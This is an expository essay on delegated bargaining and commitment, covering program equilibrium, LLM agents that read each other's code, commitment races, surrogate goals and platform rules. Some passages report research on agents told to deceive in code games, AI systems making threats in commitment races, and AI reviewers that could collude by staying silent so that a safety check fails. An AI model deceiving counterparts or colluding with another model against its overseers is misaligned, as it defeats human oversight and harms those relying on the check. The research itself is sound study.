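Some pairs of conditional commitments cannot both be kept. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both ads, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who both promise to match the other's action can keep their promises either by both cooperating or by both defecting. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises.

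*Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (Wärneryd 2014) shows that if players can see each other's strategies perfectly and respond in any way they like, no set of strategies is complete. Suppose there were a complete list, in which every strategy specifies what to do against every strategy on the list. We can then define a new strategy that, against each listed strategy, does the opposite of what that strategy does against itself. The new strategy differs from each listed strategy in how it responds to that strategy, so the list wasn't complete. Adding the new strategy doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the longer list.

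This matters because an equilibrium is a best choice from a set. If the set doesn't exist, it makes no sense to call a conditional cooperator the best choice.

Several replies avoid the problem by restricting what players can do. Tennenholtz allows only computer programs as strategies, and these form a well-defined set. Programs may run forever, though, so the model also has to ensure that they stop. Kalai and colleagues require each device to respond to the other side's device, never to the resulting action. For the shops, each ad could contain a posted price and a rule that responds to the other ad's posted price. Two shops that post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50 then both sell at $450.

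Wärneryd instead restricts what players can see. Each learns only which class the other's strategy belongs to, and may respond to that in any way. Suppose one class contains every strategy that cooperates with members of that class, and the other contains every strategy that defects against members of the first. It is then an equilibrium for both players to use a strategy that cooperates with the first class and defects against the second, and each gets a payoff of 2. With suitable classes, players can get arbitrarily close to any payoff above the level the other side could hold them to.

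This reply fits AI agents well because a counterpart needs only reliable information on whether the other agent cooperates with agents that cooperate. It doesn't need to read the whole configuration or find a copy of its own configuration. A certifier could in principle report that one fact without revealing anything else.

### Language models that write and read code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They showed each model 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was correct 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84.2% when every name in the code was replaced with meaningless text, so it did not depend only on recognising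 famous strategies by name. The models were less accurate on strategies that involve chance.

These are good results for a fairly easy question. Being wrong in about one case in eight could still be harmful when a counterpart is deciding whether to trust a program. A program's author might also write code to mislead the reader, which no one writing these 239 strategies had a reason to do.

In the main experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 played matches of ten stages. At each stage, both agents wrote programs that played ten rounds of a game against each other. From the second stage on, each agent could read the program the other had used in the previous stage. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, others to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran every pairing ten times in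 two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and one where players collect coins on a grid. In the coin game, taking a coin of the other player's colour makes the other player lose 2 points.

Deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. The honest agents lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which more successful types become more common. In the coin game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

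It is hard to tell how much of this is due to visible code, because all the agents could see each other's programs and there was no comparison group that couldn't. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when the agents mostly adapted between stages. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without anyone reading code.

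### Strategies in plain language

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) ran a tournament in which each strategy was a short text in ordinary English instead of code. He argues that analysing arbitrary programs has worked badly, and mentions a 2013 tournament in which the top three programs ignored their opponent's code and played randomly. In his game, one player, the dictator, can share 60 equally with the other or take it all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads both texts and determines which choice the dictator's text implies. Nine strategies played all 81 pairings, so each was both dictator and recipient against every strategy, including itself.

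| Strategy | Rule when it is the dictator | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the other would share with this strategy | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share with everyone | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.43 |

The table omits four conditional strategies that scored between 52 and 57. Only the top three strategies were undominated, meaning that no other strategy in the pool did at least as well against every opponent and better against some. When two other models were given the same texts, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same decision as the original in 79 of the 81 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. So a written strategy can be clear enough for different readers to interpret it almost identically.

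Circularity comes up here too, because when Mirror meets Mirror, sharing and taking are both consistent with the text. The model chose sharing because it judged the strategy to be cooperative in spirit. Glass points out that this choice comes from the judge rather than the strategy, so two companies whose agents used different judges couldn't rely on it.

Two conditional cooperators can also punish each other. The cooperation coalition takes from players who share with everyone, because those players help selfish ones survive. Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from players who share with everyone. The two strategies therefore take from each other, although both share with Mirror and with copies of themselves and take from selfish players.

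The scoring favours cooperation because Glass assumes that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. A dictator who shares loses 0.68 points and the recipient gains 3.43, so a strategy gains overall if it receives one extra share for every five it gives. If every dollar were worth the same, as it roughly is for a large company, sharing would create no joint gain. Even with this tournament's scoring, a population of selfish strategies is a Nash equilibrium, because no strategy earns more against a selfish player than another selfish player does.

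### How much the other side has to see

An agent will often know something about its counterpart without knowing its exact configuration. Duclaux and colleagues found that such partial knowledge is useless if each player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. The only equilibria without randomisation are then those of the original game, so in a prisoner's dilemma both players defect. The same applies to a buyer who can show one set of instructions and run another, or whose agent can tell a test from a real negotiation.

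They also simulated partial transparency. Eight simple programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot, played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player scored 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A program that defected against a cooperator scored 3, and the cooperator lost 1. Transparency ranged from 0, where a program had no information about its opponent, to 1, where it could identify its opponent exactly. Each program also had a caution level. At 0.8, it cooperated only if it assigned at least an 80% probability to facing a program it would cooperate with at full transparency.

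When programs with a caution of 0.8 received information about each other's behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful programs spread, and every population reached full cooperation at or above this threshold. The threshold was 0.14 at a caution of 0.5, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

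This looks more hopeful than Bagwell's example, in which a rival who was already sure of the principal's choice ignored even a very accurate report. The programs here can't ignore a report, because their code commits them to act on whatever evidence they receive. A delegate that visibly has to react to evidence can therefore benefit more from poor evidence than a person who is free to dismiss it.

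The exact thresholds mean little outside the simulation because they depend on the eight programs, and some results rest on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If the answer to that problem is the opposite of what these results assume, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues call the eight programs toy programs and say that a large gap separates them from language models.

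### Cooperation at someone else's expense

The two owners with profit targets cooperate with each other at their customers' expense. Buyers get 30 units at a price of 70 instead of 40 units at 60. That lowers their consumer surplus from 800 to 450, while the owners together gain only 100. In Fershtman and Judd's model, the owners face a prisoner's dilemma and choose aggressive contracts, but the resulting competition gives buyers a surplus of 1,152.

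Conditional commitments can keep prices high while looking like a benefit to buyers. Kalai and colleagues mention shops that promise to match any competitor's price. This promise stops competitors from winning customers by undercutting, and earlier research found that it can make the monopoly price each seller's best choice whatever the others do. Pricing agents that read each other's rules could make the same commitment without advertising it.

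Some safety methods have one AI model review another's work or argue against it. Duclaux and colleagues worry that agents used this way could collude. If each agent would gain by reporting the other but both do better when neither reports, they can cooperate by staying silent, and the check fails. In the researchers' simulations, the same transparency that lets programs cooperate makes this collusion possible, so the researchers suggest that designers control what such agents can learn about each other.

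But the same restriction would block useful agreements, because a program cannot tell whether a deal harms someone outside it unless its author builds in that check. One alternative is an audit by regulators or security teams, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note is possible when a strategy is written as code. An audit would probably expose a rule to match a particular competitor's price. It would be less effective against the target contract, because an official who read the contract would see only that a manager's bonus stops growing at a profit of 450.

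## When both sides send tough delegates

In Schelling's house sale, the seller can commit herself too. In *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, a seller who hires an intermediary can gain substantially by setting a minimum price and paying him a commission for selling above it. But if the seller's delegate won't accept less than $19,000 and the buyer's won't pay more than $16,000, the principals lose a sale they both wanted.

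### Two refusal thresholds

Suppose a buyer and a seller can split a total of 100 if they make a deal. Each sends a delegate with a refusal threshold, here the smallest share it will accept. The delegates can see each other's thresholds. Each side gets its delegate's threshold plus half of whatever remains. If the thresholds add up to more than 100, there is no deal and both principals get nothing.

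| Buyer's threshold | Seller's threshold | Left to split | Buyer gets | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | No deal | 0 | 0 |

As long as there is a deal, each extra point on a principal's threshold gets her half a point more. If she can choose 0, 40 or 60, she never wants 0, because 40 gets her 20 more whatever the other side picks, so she chooses between 40 and 60. The next table lists the buyer's payoff first.

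| | Seller picks 40 | Seller picks 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer picks 40** | 50 / 50 | 40 / 60 |
| **Buyer picks 60** | 60 / 40 | 0 / 0 |

This is the game of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the owners' prisoner's dilemma, an aggressive manager was the better choice whatever the other owner did, but in Chicken being tough is better only if the other player gives way. If both are tough, both get their worst result.

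There are two equilibria without randomisation. In one the buyer picks 60 and the seller 40, and in the other it is the reverse. Each principal prefers a different one, so they may not manage to coordinate on either. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the seller picks 60 with probability p, the buyer expects

- 50(1 − p) + 40p = 50 − 10p from a threshold of 40
- 60(1 − p) = 60 − 60p from a threshold of 60

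These are equal when p is 0.2. So each principal picks 60 a fifth of the time, both do so 4% of the time, and each gets 48 on average. They would each get 50 if they could agree to pick 40.

The 4% depends on how extreme the thresholds are. If the choice is between 10 and 90, the same calculation shows that each principal picks 90 with probability 0.8. The talks then fail 64% of the time, and each principal gets only 18 on average. The outcome is also poor if the two sides name their shares directly and receive only what they ask for. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, mentions an equilibrium of this game in which both sides randomize between asking for 30 and 70. They would fail to agree about a third of the time.

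### Getting in first

If the buyer can visibly lock in 60 before the seller chooses, she does best to pick 40, and he gets 60 instead of 48. If he could lock in any threshold, he might choose 99 and leave her with 1. She can do the same to him, so each wants to commit first. Economists have studied this kind of competition, and so have AI researchers, who call it a commitment race.

Racing to commit first makes a clash more likely. Suppose news of a commitment takes an hour to arrive, and each side commits to 60 at a random moment within 24 hours unless it has already seen the other's commitment. The two sides clash only if they commit within an hour of each other, which happens about 8% of the time. If both instead commit at random moments within the first two hours, they clash 75% of the time. Schelling's two letter-writers clash for the same reason, since each commits before the other's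 letter arrives.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies this reasoning to advanced AI systems. Its argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and it will give in to any credible threat it knows of, unless its reputation matters enough. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the other does. Which agent counts as first depends on how much each has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not necessarily on which commits earlier in time.

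Kokotajlo worries that AI systems will bind themselves before they have thought enough. In his example, two systems each decide early to punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so they end up at war when they meet.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two standard definitions of a fair deal, and they often agree. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. If two systems are dividing 100 units of computing power and one can use at most 60, the Nash solution gives each 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 37.5 to the system with the limit and 62.5 to the other. If each insists on the definition that favours it, their minimum demands add up to 112.5,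 so they reach no deal even though neither demand is outrageous.

Kokotajlo argues that even a very capable system that saw this coming could still end up in this situation, because waiting and learning is better for everyone collectively, but each agent gains by committing a little earlier than the other. To the objection that people rarely get into such fights, he replies that an AI system can make a lasting commitment just by changing its code, and that some systems may be too powerful to retaliate against. He describes his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held.

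A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligent AI (ASI) could avoid another agent's influence by making its own commitment before simulating that agent. Days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

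In June 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, published a more general model in DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. DiGiovanni considers two AI agents bargaining over a resource, and divides events into those before and after a moment T, when each agent knows which program the other has committed to. After T, the agents exchange demands. If the demands are compatible, they split the resource. Otherwise, each follows the policy it has announced for failed bargaining, which could mean leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict.

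Most of the strategy happens before T. An agent can commit to limits on how it will bargain, open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or spend time preparing. It can also commit in stages, for example by handing its later decisions to a successor with certain values while leaving the exact demand open. Its program can depend on the other's, so being first to make a high demand doesn't guarantee success.

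The model also suggests why an agent might refuse information. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program that she can't yet credibly commit to. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, hoping that she'll adapt to it. If he can see that she won't look at his demand until she can commit to her program, he has less reason to rush. But Bob can refuse information too, and then both may commit without seeing the other's choice.

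DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, or even that their beliefs about each other are accurate. This matters in Chicken, because the 4% failure rate holds only if each side knows how often the other picks 60. If each principal is sure that the other will pick 40, both will pick 60 and they will fail every time. However, the model leaves out bluffing, private information and reputation, which all affect real negotiations.

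### Commitments that may fail

Real negotiators can often back down. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, describes a 1982 model by economist Vincent Crawford in which both sides state demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, each side chooses whether to keep its demand or abandon it and take a penalty. Each learns the size of its penalty only after making its demand, so both may discover too late that the penalty is too high for them to back down.

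In a simplified version of the 40-or-60 game with uncertainty, each principal can try to lock in a threshold of 60, but the attempt succeeds only with some probability. A principal whose attempt fails can still accept 40 from one who is bound, and two unbound principals split the 100 equally.

| Chance that an attempt holds | How often each principal tries | Chance of no deal | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
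| 5% | Always | 0.25% | 49.9 |
| 10% | Always | 1% | 49.5 |
| 20% | Always | 4% | 48 |
| 50% | 40% of the time | 4% | 48 |
| 100% | 20% of the time | 4% | 48 |

(The last two rows describe the mixed equilibrium. In those cases there are also equilibria in which only one principal tries.)

When commitments are unlikely to hold, both principals attempt them, but the two commitments rarely hold at once and cause a deadlock. As commitments become more reliable, principals attempt them less often, so the chance of a deadlock stops rising. This depends on principals knowing how reliable the commitments are. If both kept attempting them every time after commitments had become 50% reliable, a quarter of their talks would fail.

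In 2008, Ellingsen and Miettinen added a cost for attempting to commit. In the example above, an attempt that holds 10% of the time gains a principal at most 1, so a cost of 2 would stop anyone from trying. A fully reliable commitment can gain her 10, so she would still attempt it at that cost. Small costs therefore mostly discourage the attempts that do little harm. Dutta notes that the inefficiency in their model may also depend on whether negotiators choose their demand and decide to commit at the same time.

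In Dutta's own model, the penalty for backing down is known in advance and grows with the amount conceded. For instance, a union leader who publicly demands a large raise may lose his job if he accepts much less. Under these conditions, a high demand can backfire by making the other side more determined.

A high demand from the buyer can strengthen the seller's commitment. Suppose he demands 80 out of 100, and each side incurs a penalty of 1 for every unit it concedes. The seller can demand 41 instead of accepting the remaining 20. Their demands then overlap by 21, so backing down would give her 20 minus a penalty of 21, and she would rather have no deal. Backing down would give him 59 minus 21, or 38, so he gives in.

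With these costs, only splits between about 33/67 and 67/33 can be equilibria. If each unit conceded costs 9, the range shrinks to between 47/53 and 53/47. As the costs grow without limit, the only remaining split divides the 100 in proportion to the two sides' costs, so a side whose cost of backing down is twice the other's gets two thirds.

In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) lets the two sides make new demands after each failure. In every equilibrium he studies, they eventually divide the whole sum, though possibly after a delay. In some, demands start out extreme and soften from round to round. If the two sides can also drop plans that would hurt them both, they agree at once. Dutta's model fits an AI agent whose user can lower its threshold after a failed round.

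Even very weak commitments can affect the price. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* gives the example of Alexis Tsipras, the Greek prime minister, who said in May 2015 that there was no chance of his government backing down on pensions and labour issues. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that violated almost all of his "red lines" in exchange for an €86 billion rescue package.

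In Tatur's model, both sides announce slightly incompatible prices. Each has a small chance of being truly bound to its price, and the other side can't observe whether it is. They almost always compromise somewhere between the two prices, and the side more likely to be bound gets the better deal. If both haggle equally well and don't mind risk, a side that is bound 2% of the time gets about twice as much of the gain as one that is bound 1% of the time. A buyer may therefore benefit from an agent's limit even if the seller thinks the buyer will probably raise it.

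Talks can often break down even when both sides would get equal shares. In Rasmusen's model, each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher raises both its share and the risk that talks break down. The side with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough, and in equilibrium each side gets half of any deal. But in his first example, the talks break down 50% of the time. The risk can be much lower if extra toughness quickly becomes dangerous.

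### People who bargain through agents

People in laboratories usually reach efficient agreements when they bargain face to face, yet real negotiations often fail. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining Through Agents*, suspected that delegation explained the difference, since most real negotiations are between agents rather than principals. Their experiment supported this, as inefficiency rose substantially when people bargained through agents.

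This is the most direct experimental evidence that delegation itself can destroy gains from trade, but it involves human agents, who may have interests of their own. According to *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, the dominant view is that lawyers prolong and escalate disputes in ways that enrich the legal profession but not their clients. An AI agent that doesn't bill by the hour has no such financial motive to prolong a dispute.

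Delegation doesn't always lead to harder bargaining. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) had principals hire agents from a competitive market to make their offers in a variant of the ultimatum game. Offers were significantly higher when principals had to use agents than when principals made the offers themselves. But in Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment, proposers kept more when they used a delegate. Choy and colleagues conclude that such differences can depend on the agents' contracts and on how much power the responder has to reject an offer.

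### Whether AI makes escalation likelier

Changing an AI agent's threshold costs nothing, whereas the cost of hiring a tough human negotiator can discourage toughness. Suppose a tough negotiator charges 5 more than an ordinary one. In the mixed equilibrium of the 40-or-60 game, each principal then hires a tough negotiator 10% of the time instead of 20%, and deadlock falls from 4% to 1%. If the difference is 10, nobody hires a tough negotiator.

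In the example of the 24-hour race, the chance of a clash depends on how long news of a commitment takes to arrive relative to how quickly both sides commit. If AI agents did everything a thousand times faster, the chance would stay the same. A clash becomes more likely if an agent can lock its threshold in a second but the other side needs ten minutes to verify the lock.

Users can also copy a successful agent. Copying would spread tough agents only up to a point, because once more than a fifth of agents use 60, those with 40 earn more. Copying is gradual, but a company that changes the default for all its users at once could overshoot that share. If every agent on the market switched to 60 overnight, every negotiation would fail until enough users switched back.

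By default, a user can easily make a tough agent more lenient again, which is probably the strongest reason to expect few permanent deadlocks. A user whose agent has missed a good deal can lower its threshold and try again a minute later. But each side may wait for the other to do so first, and a principal who wants the benefits of toughness has a reason to give up this flexibility. Technology that lets agents verify each other can make deadlocks less likely or more likely. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency can make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive, but can also let agents verify cooperative ones.

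Repeated dealing helps if both sides value the relationship. Two firms that trade every week could take turns getting 60 and 40, so that each averages 50 and no negotiation fails. However, a firm that negotiates with thousands of strangers might prefer a reputation for never giving way.

Both sides' agents may come from the same company, which could also restrain how tough they are. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models AI providers that each advise a large population of clients and want their clients' total payoff to be high. In a single-round interaction, such providers can change the equilibria only if at least one of them advises people on more than one side.

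Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators lose 2 each and two defectors lose 4 each. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 5 and the defector loses nothing. One provider advises 90% of the people on each side and another advises the remaining 10%. The large provider tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other, and the small provider tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients lose more on average (2.3) than the small provider's (0.4), but both groups lose less than the 4 they would lose if everyone defected.

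Something similar could happen with refusal thresholds. If 90% of agents set theirs at 40 because their provider wants to avoid clashes, and the other 10% set theirs at 60, the first group earns 49 on average, the second earns 54, and only 1% of talks fail. But Shaki and colleagues assume that clients follow the provider's instructions, and they describe today's models as typically optimised for individual users. Two agents that run on the same model but have different private instructions don't have a shared strategist, so the overlap among current products offers less protection against clashes than it seems to.

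For ordinary purchases in 2026, escalation doesn't look very likely. Most agents' instructions are both hidden and easy to change, so a tough threshold brings little benefit, and the agents in Liang and Xu's experiment rarely failed to reach a deal. The risk would grow if users could easily lock their agents' thresholds before counterparts had an equally quick way to see that the thresholds were locked.

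### Making a failure less costly

One remedy leaves the delegates as tough as before but reduces the damage when they clash. Suppose the buyer and the seller agree that if both delegates insist on 60, a mediator will step in. The mediator's fees and the delay use up 40 of the 100, so each principal gets 30, which looks better than nothing.

Once the delegates take the mediator into account, however, toughness becomes less risky. The equation for the mixed equilibrium changes to

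50 − 10p = 60(1 − p) + 30p

and p rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The delegates now clash a quarter of the time, and each principal gets 45 on average instead of 48. The agreement meant to soften failures has made both sides worse off.

The principals can avoid this by telling their delegates to treat mediation as if it were worth nothing. The delegates then choose 60 as often as they would without a mediator, but when they clash, the principals get 30 each.

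| What happens after a clash | Each delegate picks 60 | Talks that clash | Each principal's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| Mediation, which delegates value at 30 | 50% | 25% | 45 |
| Mediation, which delegates value at 0 | 20% | 4% | 49.2 |

The delegates in the last row have a surrogate goal, which is a goal their principals don't share, so that the harm falls on it instead of on the principals. These delegates try as hard to avoid mediation as they would to avoid losing the deal. This is still strategic delegation, but here the purpose is to make the worst outcome less bad without changing the other side's behaviour.

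*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops a general theory of such arrangements. By default, the principals tell their representatives to play as well as they can. The principals look for joint instructions that limit the representatives' options and change how the representatives value the outcomes. These instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they make the principals better off than the default, however the representatives would have played it.

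In the example, the principals don't need to know how often their delegates will clash. If the delegates never clash, the arrangement changes nothing, and if they always clash, each principal gets 30 instead of nothing. Even a buyer who expects to win with 60 against 40 loses nothing by agreeing. The argument does assume that the delegates will play the new game exactly as they would have played the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) lists this among the usual assumptions of such proofs, which are that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way and that they don't use strategies that are always worse than another.

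A language model may break this assumption. Even if told to value mediation at zero, it might treat a mediated settlement as a good result, because its training data probably describe mediation favourably. It would then be tougher than intended, and the principals could move towards the middle row of the table.

A principal may also cheat. Suppose the seller's delegate values mediation at 0 and picks 60 a fifth of the time. If the buyer secretly tells his delegate that mediation is worth 30, his delegate will always pick 60. The buyer then gets 54 on average and the seller gets 38, which is less than she would have had without a mediator. She should therefore agree to a mediator only if she can inspect how the buyer's delegate values mediation, or test it in many similar negotiations.

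*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies how much such arrangements can help players who do have beliefs about each other's play and who send programs to act for them. When programs can read each other's code, as in program equilibrium, each can be written to use the surrogate goal only if the other does too, so neither side has to adopt it first and hope the other follows.

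Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that are easier to check because others can detect a violation by watching the game. One example is disarmament, a promise not to use certain actions. A promise not to set a threshold of 60 would qualify if thresholds are visible. A promise to dislike mediation is harder to check this way, because others can't tell from a single negotiation whether it was kept.

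### Limits set by a platform

An online marketplace could impose rules on everyone's agents instead of leaving pairs of users to negotiate them. If it banned thresholds of 60, both sides would choose 40 and get 50. That is better on average than the mixed equilibrium, but a buyer who would have got 60 loses 10, so the ban is not a safe Pareto improvement. He might switch to a marketplace without the rule.

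Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, consider this kind of problem, in which a designer chooses which of several games a group of agents will play but can't predict which equilibrium they will reach. The marketplace can be sure that adding the mediator with surrogate goals is an improvement, provided the delegates behave as before, but it can't be sure that the ban is an improvement without knowing who would have given way.

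The marketplace also can't see what a deal is worth to each side. A seller's minimum of $19,000 may be a bargaining tactic, or she may truly prefer keeping her house to selling it for less. Without reliable information about her preferences, a rule against tough thresholds would stop her from refusing sales that would hurt her.

The marketplace could enforce rules about timing without this information. It could refuse to lock an agent's threshold until the agent's user has seen any threshold the other side has already locked. This would prevent accidental clashes but reward whoever is fastest. If the marketplace instead tossed a coin to decide who may commit first, the winner would choose 60 and the other side 40. Each would get 50 on average and no deal would fail, as long as nobody could commit outside the marketplace or choose a threshold above 60.

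Even without surrogate goals, a cheap mediator is worth considering. If mediation left each side with 49, both delegates would always pick 60 and end up in mediation, so both principals would get 49, compared with 45 under the expensive mediator in the earlier example. A marketplace that can't control how agents value its dispute service should therefore make the service very cheap or not offer it.

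### Agreeing to keep thresholds hidden

The buyer and the seller could also agree not to show each other their agents' thresholds. The rule for splitting the 100 depended on the delegates seeing each other's thresholds. If neither delegate can see the other's, a tough threshold has the same weakness as any other hidden contract, so both principals may as well leave theirs at 0.

This removes the reason for the race but doesn't guarantee an equal split or even a deal, because the delegates may still make incompatible demands if they expect different divisions.

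The agreement is also fragile. If both delegates have a threshold of 0, each principal gets 50. A buyer who breaks the agreement by locking in a threshold of 60 and proving it to the seller gets 80. The seller can protect herself by visibly refusing to look at the proof, though the buyer may find evidence that she can't avoid seeing. A marketplace could help by carrying only offers and acceptances between agents, not attestations or copies of instructions. It would have less control over a buyer who publishes his commitment on his own website.

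Complete secrecy would also prevent useful inspection. If the seller can't examine any part of the buyer's agent, she can't check that it has the agreed surrogate goal, and her agent can't make its cooperation depend on his agent's. The two sides could instead have a certifier report whether each agent follows the agreed fallback rule, without revealing the agent's threshold or its user's private information.
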